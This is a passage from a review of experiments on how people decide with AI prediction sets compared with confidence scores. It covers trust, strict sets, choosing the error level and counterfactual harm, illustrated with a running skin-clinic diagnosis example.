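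People make a similar mistake with confidence intervals, which are ranges that contain an unknown quantity, such as an average, at a stated rate over repeated studies. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) gave psychology researchers and students a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.4 and six statements about it. Among the researchers, 59% accepted that there was a 95% probability that the true mean lay between 0.1 and 0.4, as did 58% of first-year students, who had not yet studied the subject. All six statements were false by the strict definition, and the lack of a correct option may have encouraged people to accept at least one. It is reasonable to expect the same mistake with prediction sets, but this survey did not test it.

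People also misread confidence scores, but they can learn to correct them. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly named the most common color in a cloud of moving dots. The colors were equally common, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue. Each person judged 50 answers and learned immediately after each one whether the AI was right.

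| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with inflated or deflated scores as with the standard ones. Reversed scores were much harder, and 44% of that group failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% of each other group. This suggests that people can adjust for a score that is consistently too high or too low, but many struggle to give up the idea that more confidence means more accuracy. It also suggests that any benefit from deliberately inflated scores, such as those Vodrahalli and colleagues tested, could fade as users see the results.

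The task made learning unusually easy because someone who used the scores perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, and participants had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had people identify cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Without help, only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed that its confidence didn't match its accuracy.

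In a second experiment, the researchers told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters then recognised the problem. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers and rejected more of its good advice, so their final decisions did not improve significantly. To benefit from knowing that a score is ten points too high, a person apparently also has to correct the score without discounting the answer itself.

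A doctor is in a worse position to learn than the people who watched the dots, because she finds out many of the correct diagnoses late or never. She would probably take even longer to learn to correct for sets than for confidence scores. Confidence scores lie on one scale, so what she learns from answers at 80% also helps her judge answers at 70%. But seven diagnoses can form 127 different non-empty sets, and experience with "eczema or ringworm" does little to help her judge how often "mole or melanoma" turns out to be melanoma.

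## Experiments comparing sets with point predictions and confidence scores

To find out whether people decide better with prediction sets or confidence scores, researchers have to give sets to one group and scores to another. Three trials between 2022 and 2024 let people use or ignore sets as they liked, but only one made this comparison.

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, compared sets with a single answer without a confidence score. Cresswell and colleagues compared sets with fixed-length lists, also without scores. Of the three experiments, only *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included scores. All three teams recruited members of the public through Prolific, an online platform, and built their sets with RAPS, a conformal method that penalizes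 large sets.

| Trial | People | What the other groups saw | Confidence scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbar and colleagues, first study | 30 | Top answer | No |
| Babbar and colleagues, second study | 60 | Shorter sets, with some cases handed over | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 600 | Top answer, top ten answers or no help | Yes |
| Cresswell and colleagues, main trial | 450 | Top three answers or no help | No |

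### Sets against a bare answer

Babbar and colleagues showed 30 people the same 18 photographs from CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes. Half the participants saw the model's top answer with each photograph, and half saw a prediction set with an error level of 10%. Both groups labelled 76% of the photographs correctly, but participants shown sets rated their trust in the model at 8.00 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.87 for those shown single answers.

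The choice of photographs favored the sets. For six of the 18, the researchers picked photographs on which the top answer was wrong but the set contained the right label. The people shown sets still did no better overall. Cresswell and colleagues object that picking photographs by hand also breaks exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer applied.

With 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Its margins of error allow for a difference of about seven percentage points in either direction. The researchers conclude in their abstract that sets improve the performance of people working with a model, but in this comparison only the ratings improved.

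### Handing over some cases to shorten the other sets

Prediction sets can be too long to be very useful. When Babbar and colleagues applied APS to a standard CIFAR-100 model, a fifth of the sets held more than 15 labels. To address this, they combined sets with learned deferral, so that the model leaves some cases to the person without suggestions and shows sets for the rest.

To keep the coverage guarantee, the designer trains the deferral rule first, removes from the calibration data every case the rule would defer to a human, and computes the threshold from the remaining cases. A new case that the rule does not defer has passed the same filter as those calibration cases, so it is exchangeable with them and the usual rank argument applies. The guarantee does not cover deferred cases.

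Suppose the clinic has 99 calibration photographs and an error level of 10%, so its threshold is the 90th smallest conformal score. The deferral rule defers 20 of the photographs, including the nine with the highest scores. The threshold is now the 72nd smallest of the remaining 79 scores, which is lower, so each set contains fewer diagnoses.

In tests on CIFAR-100, handing over 20% of the cases cut the average set from 3.75 labels to 2.36. Handing over cases also shrinks the calibration sample, so a designer who hands over 20% needs about 25% more calibration data to keep coverage as stable as before.

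Deferral shortens the sets only if it removes enough of the model's worst cases. A lower average loss on the cases the model keeps is not always enough, although Babbar and colleagues also offer a proof that it is. Suppose the model gave the true label a softmax value of 0.90 in 50 of 100 calibration photographs, 0.50 in 41 and 0.10 in nine. The cut-off for a 10% error level is 0.50. If the rule hands over 20 photographs from the middle group, the average loss falls. But the nine photographs at 0.10 now make up 11% of the remaining 80, so the cut-off has to drop to 0.10, which lets more labels into the sets.

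In the second study, 60 people labelled 15 photographs. Half of them saw ordinary sets. The other half saw shorter sets for 12 photographs and, for the other three, a message that the model's prediction was uncertain and the decision was left to them. This group was right 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the people with ordinary sets (*p* = 0.002).

Here too, the choice of photographs favored the method. The researchers chose 12 for which the shorter set still contained the right label, so shortening it did no harm. They chose the other three because the ordinary set did not contain the right label, so deferring those to people could only help. People who saw the misleading sets picked a wrong label from them 93% of the time. The group averages imply that people who saw the deferral message instead were right on between a quarter and a third of the same photographs. The study shows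 that deferral can help when it removes bad sets, but not how often it would help on unselected photographs.

### Sets against answers with confidence scores

Zhang and colleagues asked 600 people in the United States to label photographs from ImageNet, choosing among all 1,000 classes with the help of a search tool. A quarter of them saw no predictions. The others saw the model's top answer with its softmax value, its top ten answers with their softmax values, or a prediction set with a 95% coverage target. The sets listed labels in order of the model's confidence but showed no numbers. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

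Each person labelled 16 photographs. Four were clean, and the researchers had used software to add heavy blur, snow or frost to the other 12. Half were easy for the model, meaning it gave the true label a score of about 0.49 or more, and half were hard.

People were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with prediction sets. Each display raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, but the three differed from one another by at most three points.

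Even that small lead for sets depends on the mix of photographs. On clean ones, people were right 73% of the time with sets, 74% with the top answer and 76% with the top ten. On corrupted ones, they were right 63% of the time with sets and 59% with either of the other displays. At these rates, if a quarter of the photographs had been corrupted instead of three quarters, overall accuracy would have been about 70% with sets and 72% with the top ten. Sets beat the top-ten display only if more than about two fifths of the photographs are corrupted.

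The model alone was right on 73% of the clean photographs and 52% of the corrupted ones. People with help did about as well as the model on clean photographs and better than it on corrupted ones, whichever display they used. The clinicians using PanDerm, by contrast, did not outperform the model.

The next table breaks the results down further. Each cell gives people's accuracy and, in parentheses, the share of photographs for which the display contained the right label.

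| Photographs | Average set size | Top answer | Top ten | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
| Corrupted, easy | 17 | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

On the easy corrupted photographs, the top answer was always right, so the other labels in the set could only distract people. People were ten percentage points less accurate with sets than with the top answer alone.

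On the hard corrupted photographs, the top answer was almost always wrong. Where the sets were shorter, people without help were right 24% of the time. Seeing the top answer seems to have made them less accurate, while seeing a set nearly doubled the unaided rate. Where the sets averaged 91 labels, people were no more accurate with them (51%) than without help (52%), and both displays with scores lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a designer might do better to withhold predictions in such cases.

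Surprisingly, unaided people did much better on the photographs with the longest sets than on those with shorter ones. Each row for hard photographs covers only ten photographs, so the last row may contain ones that happened to be easy for people. The trial's statistical model accounts for differences among participants but not for chance in which photographs the researchers chose, so the reported intervals understate the true uncertainty.

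The corrupted photographs also gave sets an advantage that they might not have elsewhere. Blur and snow made the softmax values unreliable, which hurt the displays with scores. These corruptions also break exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds. But the sets for the hard photographs chosen for the trial still contained the right label 90% of the time. Across all the photographs with these five types of corruption, coverage ranged from 72% to 91%. Nearly all the misses must have been among the hard photographs, since the true label of an easy one is normally at or near the top of the model's ranking. A set for a typical hard corrupted photograph would therefore probably have been less reliable than those in the trial.

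Zhang and colleagues describe the advantages of sets as relatively small, and note that a designer might gain more by using the calibration photographs to train a better model. *Conformal prediction and people* (2024), a blog post about the trial, adds that the guarantee may mislead people in real use. The researchers calibrated the sets beforehand, but people's reactions to a model can change the data that follow.

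### Sets against a fixed number of answers

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether a list that varies in length with the model's uncertainty helps people more than a fixed list of three answers. The fixed list might help simply by offering alternatives. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and, within each task, to no help, the model's top three answers or a conformal set.

For a fair comparison, the two lists had to be equally reliable, so the researchers measured how often the top three answers missed the truth in the calibration data and used that rate as the error level for the sets. The first task was to name objects photographed from odd angles, with each picture visible for 0.22 seconds. The second was to identify the emotion in a Reddit comment, and the third was to classify a name in a Wikipedia sentence, for example as a company or an athlete.

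The table gives effect sizes for accuracy as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within groups.

| Task | Average set size | Sets vs top three | Sets vs no help | Top three vs no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Names | 1.82 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the 0.3 for objects. In the emotion task, the effect of 0.4 corresponded to people being right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with the top three answers. People did better with sets on all three tasks, even though the top three answers included the correct one slightly more often on the new cases. A later trial by the same group, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), also found that people mostly did better with sets than with no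 help.

People given prediction sets finished the name task much faster than either of the other groups (*d* = 0.9 in both comparisons), but speed did not differ significantly on the other two tasks.

Participants in the trial did not see confidence scores or the order in which the model ranked the labels. The trial therefore shows that a list of varying length is better than a list of three, but it cannot show that either is better than a top answer with its score. The missing comparison matters because the model alone was right more often than people with sets on two of the three tasks, including the emotion task, where its top answer was right 67.2% of the time. People did better than the model only in the object task, and they did so even without help.

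The quality of the model also affected how much the sets helped. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the object task with a weaker model, which was right 61.1% of the time compared with 83.3% for the original. The stronger model helped people much more when they saw sets than when they saw the top three answers, because it produced more sets with a single label. For objects the model often got wrong, such as bandages and batteries, people with sets tended to do worse than people with no help.

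### Do longer sets cause more mistakes?

In both of the larger trials, people made more mistakes when the set was longer. On the clean, hard photographs in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, people were right 74% of the time when the sets averaged 8 labels and 53% of the time when the sets averaged 51. The researchers suspect that reading a long list is mentally demanding. When people with sets got a clean photograph wrong, the right label was in the set 60% of the time.

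However, the longer and shorter sets were for different photographs. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people who saw no sets also did worse on the cases for which the model would have produced long ones. Part of the pattern therefore arises because those cases were harder, whatever the display.

A better test is to change the length of the sets while keeping the cases and the coverage the same. Cresswell and colleagues did this for the emotion task by tuning RAPS less well, which raised the average set from 2.49 labels to 2.77. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, but the difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it could be chance. In the second study by Babbar and colleagues, both groups saw a set containing the right label for 12 of the photographs. On those, people were right 88% of the time with the shorter sets and 81% with the longer ones (*p* = 0.058). Neither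 result is conclusive alone, but together they make it likely that unnecessary labels reduce accuracy somewhat.

In the emotion task, people were about equally accurate with sets of the same length under both versions of RAPS. The less well-tuned version did worse because it produced fewer single-label sets, which people used best. Suppose people are right 75% of the time when they see one label and 55% when they see several. If a designer's choices turn ten of every hundred sets from single-label sets into longer ones, accuracy falls by two percentage points.

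A designer can shorten the sets by improving the model, tuning the conformal score or lowering the coverage target. These experiments support the first two. Lowering the target also removes the correct answer from some sets, so it could help or hurt the people using them.

### Accuracy and trust

In the first study by Babbar and colleagues, participants who saw prediction sets trusted the model more than those who saw only its top answer. However, the set group read that the classifier was 90% sure the answer was in the set, while the other group saw no number, so the extra trust might have come from the "90%". That wording also treats the coverage rate as a probability for one photograph, which the guarantee does not support.

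On the easiest third of the photographs, people shown sets were more confident in their own answers than people shown single answers, but no more accurate. They rated their confidence at 8.82 out of 10, compared with 7.88 for people shown single answers. They were right 87% of the time, compared with 90%, a difference well within chance.

Zhang and colleagues found little sign that people value sets more than scores. At the end of the trial, they asked participants how much of their earnings they would pay to use the same display again. The averages were $1.70 for the top answer, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.78 for sets. Each display had raised participants' earnings by less than a dollar, so all three groups overvalued their displays.

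People's choices may be a better measure of trust than their ratings. For the corrupted photographs in that trial, 48% of the people shown sets took every answer from the display, compared with 25% of those shown the top ten and 3% of those shown the top answer. Some of this reliance was justified, because the sets contained the right label more often. When describing how they used the sets, about 39% of people said they looked at the list first and then judged it for themselves, while 23% said they formed an opinion before checking it.

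In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people took their answer from the set about as often as the stated coverage would suggest:

| Task | Stated coverage | Answers taken from the set | Answers taken from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Emotions | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The researchers suggest that the varying length of the sets may help people see which ones to trust, but the match in overall rates is weak evidence for this. Suppose a person sees 100 sets, of which eight omit the right answer, and rejects eight at random. The person's acceptance rate matches the 92% of sets that contain the right answer, yet on average fewer than one of the rejected sets omits it. To show that people trust sets appropriately, researchers have to report how often people reject the sets that are wrong. In the study by Babbar and colleagues, three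 photographs had misleading sets, and participants almost never rejected those sets.

If prediction sets make a doctor trust the model more without helping her spot its mistakes, she could overlook melanomas she would have noticed on her own. High trust ratings should therefore count as a benefit of a display only if people also make better decisions with it.

### Experts and numerical estimates

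The participants in these trials had no special training. Experts might use sets better because they can more easily choose among the listed answers, or they might gain less because they already know the plausible alternatives. The dermatology trials by Tschandl and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues gave experts the model's probabilities, but neither compared those probabilities with sets.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a randomized experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient cases with language model output in different formats. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade-press report on the experiment, step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while differential diagnoses (lists of conditions that could explain the findings) made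 radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. The evidence is indirect because these lists were not conformal sets and had no stated coverage, but it counts against the idea that showing experts several possibilities is enough to make them question a model.

Experts may also notice unlikely labels in a prediction set. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for images of cervical cells with the sets of labels that several experts had given each image. The conformal sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones. A set with good coverage can therefore differ quite a lot from the labels experts would consider, though the study did not test decisions.

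When a model predicts a number, a trial has to measure how close people's estimates come to the true value. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020), 95 people estimated the rents of seven apartments, saw a model's estimate and could then revise their own. Some also saw a graph of the rents possible under the model. The researchers treated the model's estimate as the true price when they paid people for accuracy, so they could measure how far a display moved people towards the model's estimate, but not whether it brought them closer to the real rent.

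### Would a good confidence score do as well?

So far, sets and confidence scores have performed about equally well. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, sets led overall by two to three percentage points, but a different mix of photographs would have removed that lead. Hullman, who also worked on that trial, wrote with colleagues a year later that the value of sets for human decisions "remains elusive".

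The best evidence for sets comes from the clean, hard photographs with shorter sets. On these, people were right ten percentage points more often with sets than with the top ten answers, although the intervals for the two groups overlapped. Bad scores are less likely to explain this difference than one on the corrupted photographs, because the model's scores were well calibrated on clean photographs as a whole.

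But nobody can know that a photograph is "hard" in this sense before learning its true label, because the researchers defined difficulty by the model's score for that label. A calibrated model is wrong on one in five of the answers it scores at 80%, and this definition counts those cases as hard. A clinic therefore couldn't show sets for hard photographs and scores for easy ones. It would have to choose the display using something it can observe beforehand, such as the top score or the size of the set, and none of the trials tested such a rule.

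The results from Cresswell and colleagues are also consistent with a good confidence score helping people as much as sets did. Their sets helped most when they held a single label. Such a set is much like a point prediction marked as confident, and a high score beside the top answer could give people nearly the same information. In the emotion task, people with sets were right eight percentage points less often than they would have been if they had always accepted the model's top answer. People would not accept every answer, so this doesn't prove that a score would have worked better than sets, but it does show how much room there was for a display that the trial left out to improve accuracy.

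The most useful missing comparison is between calibrated scores and a set that shows a calibrated score beside each label. The top-ten display tested by Zhang and colleagues comes close, but it always showed ten labels and used the model's original softmax values. They propose a comparison with recalibrated values. If people's accuracy varied as much as it did in the emotion task, where the standard deviation was about nine percentage points, about 140 people in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference.

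## Restricting the choice to the set and limiting harm

In the trials described so far, people could reject a prediction set and give any answer. To get the most from the sets, they had to notice when one omitted the correct answer, and they seldom did. Under a stricter design, the software accepts only answers from the set, so people no longer need to judge when to reject it. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed this design and a way to choose its error level.

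### Why accuracy can peak at a middle error level

With a strict set, a person is certain to be wrong whenever the set omits the truth. If coverage is exactly 1 − α, then

$$P(\text{right}) = (1-\alpha) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{truth in set}).$$

Raising α shrinks the first factor but usually increases the second, because a shorter list has fewer wrong answers to choose from. The table uses invented figures for a doctor who is right 76% of the time when working alone and a model whose top answer is right 85% of the time.

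| Error level (α) | Sets with the truth | Doctor right when the set has the truth | Doctor right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (all seven diagnoses) | 100% | 76% | 76% |
| 2% | 98% | 88% | 86% |
| 5% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| 15% (top answer only) | 85% | 100% | 85% |

Raising the error level from 2% to 5% removes the correct answer from three more sets in every 100, but the doctor chooses much better from the rest. At 5%, she does better than either she or the model would alone, because she corrects some of the model's rankings within the short list. Raising the level to 10% removes the correct answer from another five sets in every 100, and she gains little in return because the remaining choices are already so easy. At still higher levels, many sets are empty, and if the designer lets her choose freely in those cases, her accuracy moves back towards 76%.

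The 2022 paper tested the design only on a simulated expert. The simulation takes the rates at which people working alone confuse each pair of labels and rescales them to the labels in the set. If doctors call a real melanoma "melanoma" 60% of the time, "mole" 30% and "keratosis" 10%, the simulation predicts that they will correctly choose "melanoma" 60/70, or 86%, of the time when the set contains only "melanoma" and "keratosis".

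On small photographs sorted into ten classes, people alone were right 94.7% of the time and the best classifier 96.4%. The simulated person reached 99.0% with that classifier's sets and 98.0% with the best fixed-length list. In simulations on artificial data, accuracy rose with α to a peak and then fell, and more accurate experts did best with lower α and longer sets. The formula assumes that removing one label doesn't change how people compare the others, which often isn't true of real choices. Straitouri and colleagues therefore also simulated a person who gained nothing from a shorter list unless it contained only the correct label. Even this person classified the photographs more accurately with sets than alone, because so many sets contained only the correct label.

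### Strict and lenient sets with real people

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, replaced the simulated expert with 2,751 people on Prolific, who made 194,407 predictions. They sorted 1,200 noisy photographs into 16 classes, such as bears, ovens and trucks. Alone, they were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the classifier. The researchers collected answers for every set that their classifier and 120 calibration images could produce for each photograph. In the strict version, people could choose only from the set. The lenient version added an "Other" option that let them pick any label.

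People were more accurate with the strict version across the whole range of competitive error levels. The lenient version can lower accuracy, even though it offers every choice the strict one does and more, because people can use "Other" to leave a set that contains the correct answer as well as one that doesn't. Suppose 95 of 100 sets contain the correct answer. A person leaves six of these and gets all six wrong, when she would have gotten four right by staying. She also leaves three of the five sets that lack the correct answer, and gets two of those cases right. Overall, she has two fewer correct answers than she would have had without the extra option.

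Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain their result with a count from the lenient version, in which wrong answers when the set contained the correct label outnumbered right answers when it didn't. That count doesn't isolate the cause, because it includes people who picked a wrong label from a set containing the correct one, an error the strict version would also have allowed. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is better evidence. But the trial had no group that saw a top answer with a confidence score, so it can't show that strict sets are better than the usual display.

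Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* that restricted sets have let people do better than either people or the classifier alone in tasks like this one. They then tested the idea on a series of linked decisions. In their game, 1,600 people fought a wildfire on a grid by choosing one burning tile at a time to put out, and the software blocked the tiles that an AI agent rated as poor choices. The sets of tiles left to choose from were not conformal and had no stated coverage.

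With the best setting, players scored about 30% better than players without help and 2.3% better than the agent alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from making people play more like the agent. The researchers picked the best setting from the same games they used to measure its lead over the agent, which tends to exaggerate a lead this small.

### Searching for the best error level

A designer could find the best α by testing people at every possible level, but 120 calibration cases allow up to 120 different thresholds, and people answer fewer cases correctly in each test of a bad one. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez shorten the search by using one known property of the sets and one assumption about them.

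Conformal sets for the same case are always nested, so lowering α can add labels but never remove any. Monotonicity is the further assumption that a person who picks the true label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. Under this assumption, a person who misses the true label in a set that contains it would also have missed it in any larger set.

Suppose the dark spot is a melanoma, and the doctor sees "mole, melanoma or keratosis". Her answer also settles what would have happened with most of the other sets:

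| Her answer | With "mole" | With "mole or melanoma" | With all seven diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (right) | Wrong | Right | Unknown |
| Keratosis (wrong) | Wrong | Unknown | Wrong |

The algorithm first tries the middle threshold, then repeatedly tries the middle of those still unsettled. It needs about seven answers to cover all 120 thresholds, while a plain search would need 120. It then drops the thresholds that are clearly worse than the best one and starts again. With *m* thresholds and *t* cases, the guaranteed limit on correct answers lost during the search grows with $\sqrt{t \log m}$ instead of $\sqrt{t\,m}$, apart from a factor common to both. In the trial's data, this search found error levels that gave higher accuracy than the one chosen with the simulated expert.

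Nobody can test monotonicity for an individual, because a person can't see the same case for the first time twice. To test whether it holds on average, the researchers sorted the photographs by difficulty and the people by skill, then compared accuracy across sets of different sizes that contained the truth. Smaller sets led to more correct answers, except on easy photographs, where people were nearly always right. The researchers had too few answers to check individual photographs, so they may have missed some exceptions. These probably matter little to the search, because when the researchers shuffled the results for every photograph to break the pattern, one version of the algorithm still chose an error level with accuracy only 3.8% below the best.

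The search requires the true label after each decision, which a skin clinic may not get for a year. It also exposes some patients to poor thresholds while it runs. The earlier question of whether such tuning counts as manipulation is more pressing here, because a doctor can't overrule a badly chosen strict set.

### Counterfactual harm

Higher average accuracy is no comfort to a patient whose doctor would have made the right diagnosis without the software. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, measure how often this happens. Let *y* be the truth, *a* the answer a person gives alone, and $A_C$ the answer the same person would have given when restricted to the set *C*. The counterfactual harm in that case is

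$$h = E\big[\max\big(0,\; \mathbf{1}\{a = y\} - \mathbf{1}\{A_C = y\}\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if not. The expectation is there because nobody observes $A_C$. Harm can be above zero only if the person was right alone.

Under monotonicity, a person who was right alone would also be right with any set that contained the truth. Harm then occurs exactly when the person was right alone and the set omits the truth. A clinic can count such cases in old records before it uses the software on any patient. Suppose doctors working alone were right about 760 of 1,000 past patients, and the new sets would have omitted the truth for 30 of those 760. The harm rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%.

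If monotonicity holds only on average, as in the test above, the clinic can calculate only a range for the harm rate. Suppose the sets contain the correct diagnosis for the other 730 patients and for 220 of the 240 whom the doctors misdiagnosed. With the sets, doctors would be right about at least 730 of these 950 patients, but not necessarily the same 730 as without them. Up to 220 patients could lose a correct diagnosis while 220 others gained one. The harm rate is therefore between 3% and 25%, and the range was often wide in the researchers' data too.

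To cap the harm, they use conformal risk control, which extends the reasoning behind coverage to other kinds of error. The designer shortens the sets as far as possible while keeping

$$\frac{\text{harmed cases in the calibration data} + 1}{n+1} \le \text{cap}.$$

As in the coverage formula, the extra 1 accounts for the new patient, who is counted as harmed here to be safe. With 999 past patients and a cap of 1%, the sets may harm at most nine of them. With fewer than 99 past patients, the sets can't meet the cap even if they harm none of them, so the doctor has to see every diagnosis. The method relies on monotonicity, which means that lengthening the sets never increases the number of harmed patients. Like basic coverage, the guarantee holds on average over calibration samples and new patients.

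The cap can reduce accuracy considerably. Suppose that, in the first table, doctors alone would have been right in half of the cases where the set omits the correct diagnosis. Harm is then 2.5% at an error level of 5%, and 1% at an error level of 2%. With a 1% cap on harm, the clinic has to use the lower error level, and accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. Per 1,000 patients, the cap spares 15 from harm, but about 55 others miss a correct diagnosis they would have received with the shorter sets.

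In tests on the noisy photographs with five classifiers, Straitouri and colleagues found that the most accurate sets always exceeded a 1% cap on harm. The real answers from the 2023 trial showed the same trade-off between accuracy and harm. Only the full list caused no harm. Their measure of harm also counts all errors equally.

### The most accurate set may omit the likeliest answer

Conformal prediction always fills a set from the top of the model's ranking. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is often not the best way to help a person who must choose from the set. In its example, three labels have true probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When the first label is the truth, the expert picks one of the three at random. When the second or third is the truth, the expert picks it 60% of the time and otherwise picks the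 first.

| Set | Expert right |
|---|---|
| First label only | 40% |
| First and second | 41% |
| All three | 49% |
| Second and third | 60% |

The best set omits the most likely label, because that label mainly confuses the expert. No conformal method that follows the model's ranking can produce this set, even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case when there are many labels. De Toni and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm, which builds sets by repeatedly adding the label that most improves the expert's predicted accuracy. On the noisiest photographs, it raised a simulated person's accuracy from 86.0% with the best conformal sets to 87.4%. With less noise, the gain was either about half a percentage point or zero. These figures are probably optimistic, because the simulated person's choices followed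 exactly the formula that the algorithm used to predict them.

The greedy sets probably make the display less honest. The objection to tuning α to doctors' reactions applies more strongly here, because a set could omit melanoma when it has a 40% chance of being the correct diagnosis, and the doctor could not choose it.

### Letting the person propose the set

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) reverses this order. The person first lists the plausible answers, and the model then removes some and adds others. The designer sets a maximum for harm, here the share of cases in which the model removes the true answer from a list that contained it, and a minimum for the share of missed true answers that the model must add back. Noorani and colleagues prove that the smallest sets within these limits use two cut-offs, one for answers on the person's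 list and one for all other answers.

Suppose a clinic has 148 past cases, and the doctor's list contained the correct diagnosis in 99 of them. To drop at most 5% of the correct diagnoses she lists, the clinic sets one threshold at the 95th smallest of the 99 conformal scores from those cases. To add at least 70% of the correct diagnoses she misses, it sets another at the 35th smallest of the 49 scores from the other cases. If these thresholds are 0.95 and 0.85, the model keeps her diagnoses with softmax values of at least 0.05 and adds others with values of at least 0.15. If she lists "mole or keratosis" for the dark spot, both stay and the model adds melanoma, which has a softmax value of 0.24.

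On the noisiest photographs, the two labels that people chose most often included the correct one 80% of the time. With the limits above, the revised sets included it 90% of the time and were shorter, averaging 1.49 labels. The model's own sets averaged 1.65 labels for about the same coverage. But no one revised a list or made a decision in these tests. The researchers built the human lists from existing data by pooling several people's answers for each photograph, so one person's list might be worse.

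The guarantee also assumes that people go on writing the same kind of lists. A doctor who learns that the model catches her omissions may list less. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, therefore adjust the cut-offs after every case, and extend the method to conversations in which both sides revise their sets several times. The user defines harm for the task. It might mean that the model's set omits a truth on the person's current list, or one that the person has listed twice running. If *E* is 1 when harm occurs in a case and 0 otherwise, the harm threshold τ changes by

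$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \max\{0,\; \tau + \eta\,(E - \varepsilon)\},$$

where ε is the permitted harm rate and η the step size. One harmful case loosens the threshold noticeably, and each harmless case tightens it a little. After *T* cases, the harm rate is at most ε + (1 + η)/(η*T*), however people behave. With a step of 0.05 and 1,000 cases, the excess is at most 2.1 percentage points. As with the search for α, someone has to supply the truth after each case.

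Fifty people tried this system in 1,000 rounds of a counting task. They saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed the number of target shapes as a range of three numbers. They then saw the model's set and a second glimpse of the picture, and revised their range. They were free to ignore the model. In one group, people whose first range included the correct number dropped it from their revised range 5.1% of the time when the model's set included it, and 35.3% of the time when the set left it out. Harder pictures may explain part of that difference, since they could mislead both the model and the person. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is safer evidence, and it showed that people dropped correct answers more often when the permitted harm rate was 30% than when it was 5%.

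### What the person gives up

A doctor often has information that the classifier lacks, unlike the people in the photograph trial. In the earlier example of patients with the set "eczema", half of the 30 who owned a cat with bald patches had ringworm. With a strict set, the doctor has to choose eczema for all 30, even if she knows about the cat. De Toni and colleagues acknowledge that if people had no information beyond the model's, combining human and model predictions might not be a worthwhile goal. Strict sets therefore limit the use of the knowledge that justifies keeping a doctor involved.

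How much this matters depends on how often doctors have such knowledge. Suppose that requiring doctors to choose from the set adds 20 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients, because they can no longer reject a set that contains the right diagnosis. That gain disappears if, for 20 others of those patients, the set omits the right diagnosis and the doctor would have known to choose it. A clinic could estimate both numbers by having doctors record a diagnosis before the software restricts their choice.

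Strict sets also make it less clear who is responsible for an error. Noorani and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that people, not AI systems, are accountable for decisions. But a doctor can hardly be held accountable for missing a melanoma that the software did not let her choose. Much of the responsibility for that error belongs to whoever set the error level. Accountability is easier to assign when the person proposes the list and remains free to choose any option, though the doctor may still drop a correct diagnosis because the model excluded it.

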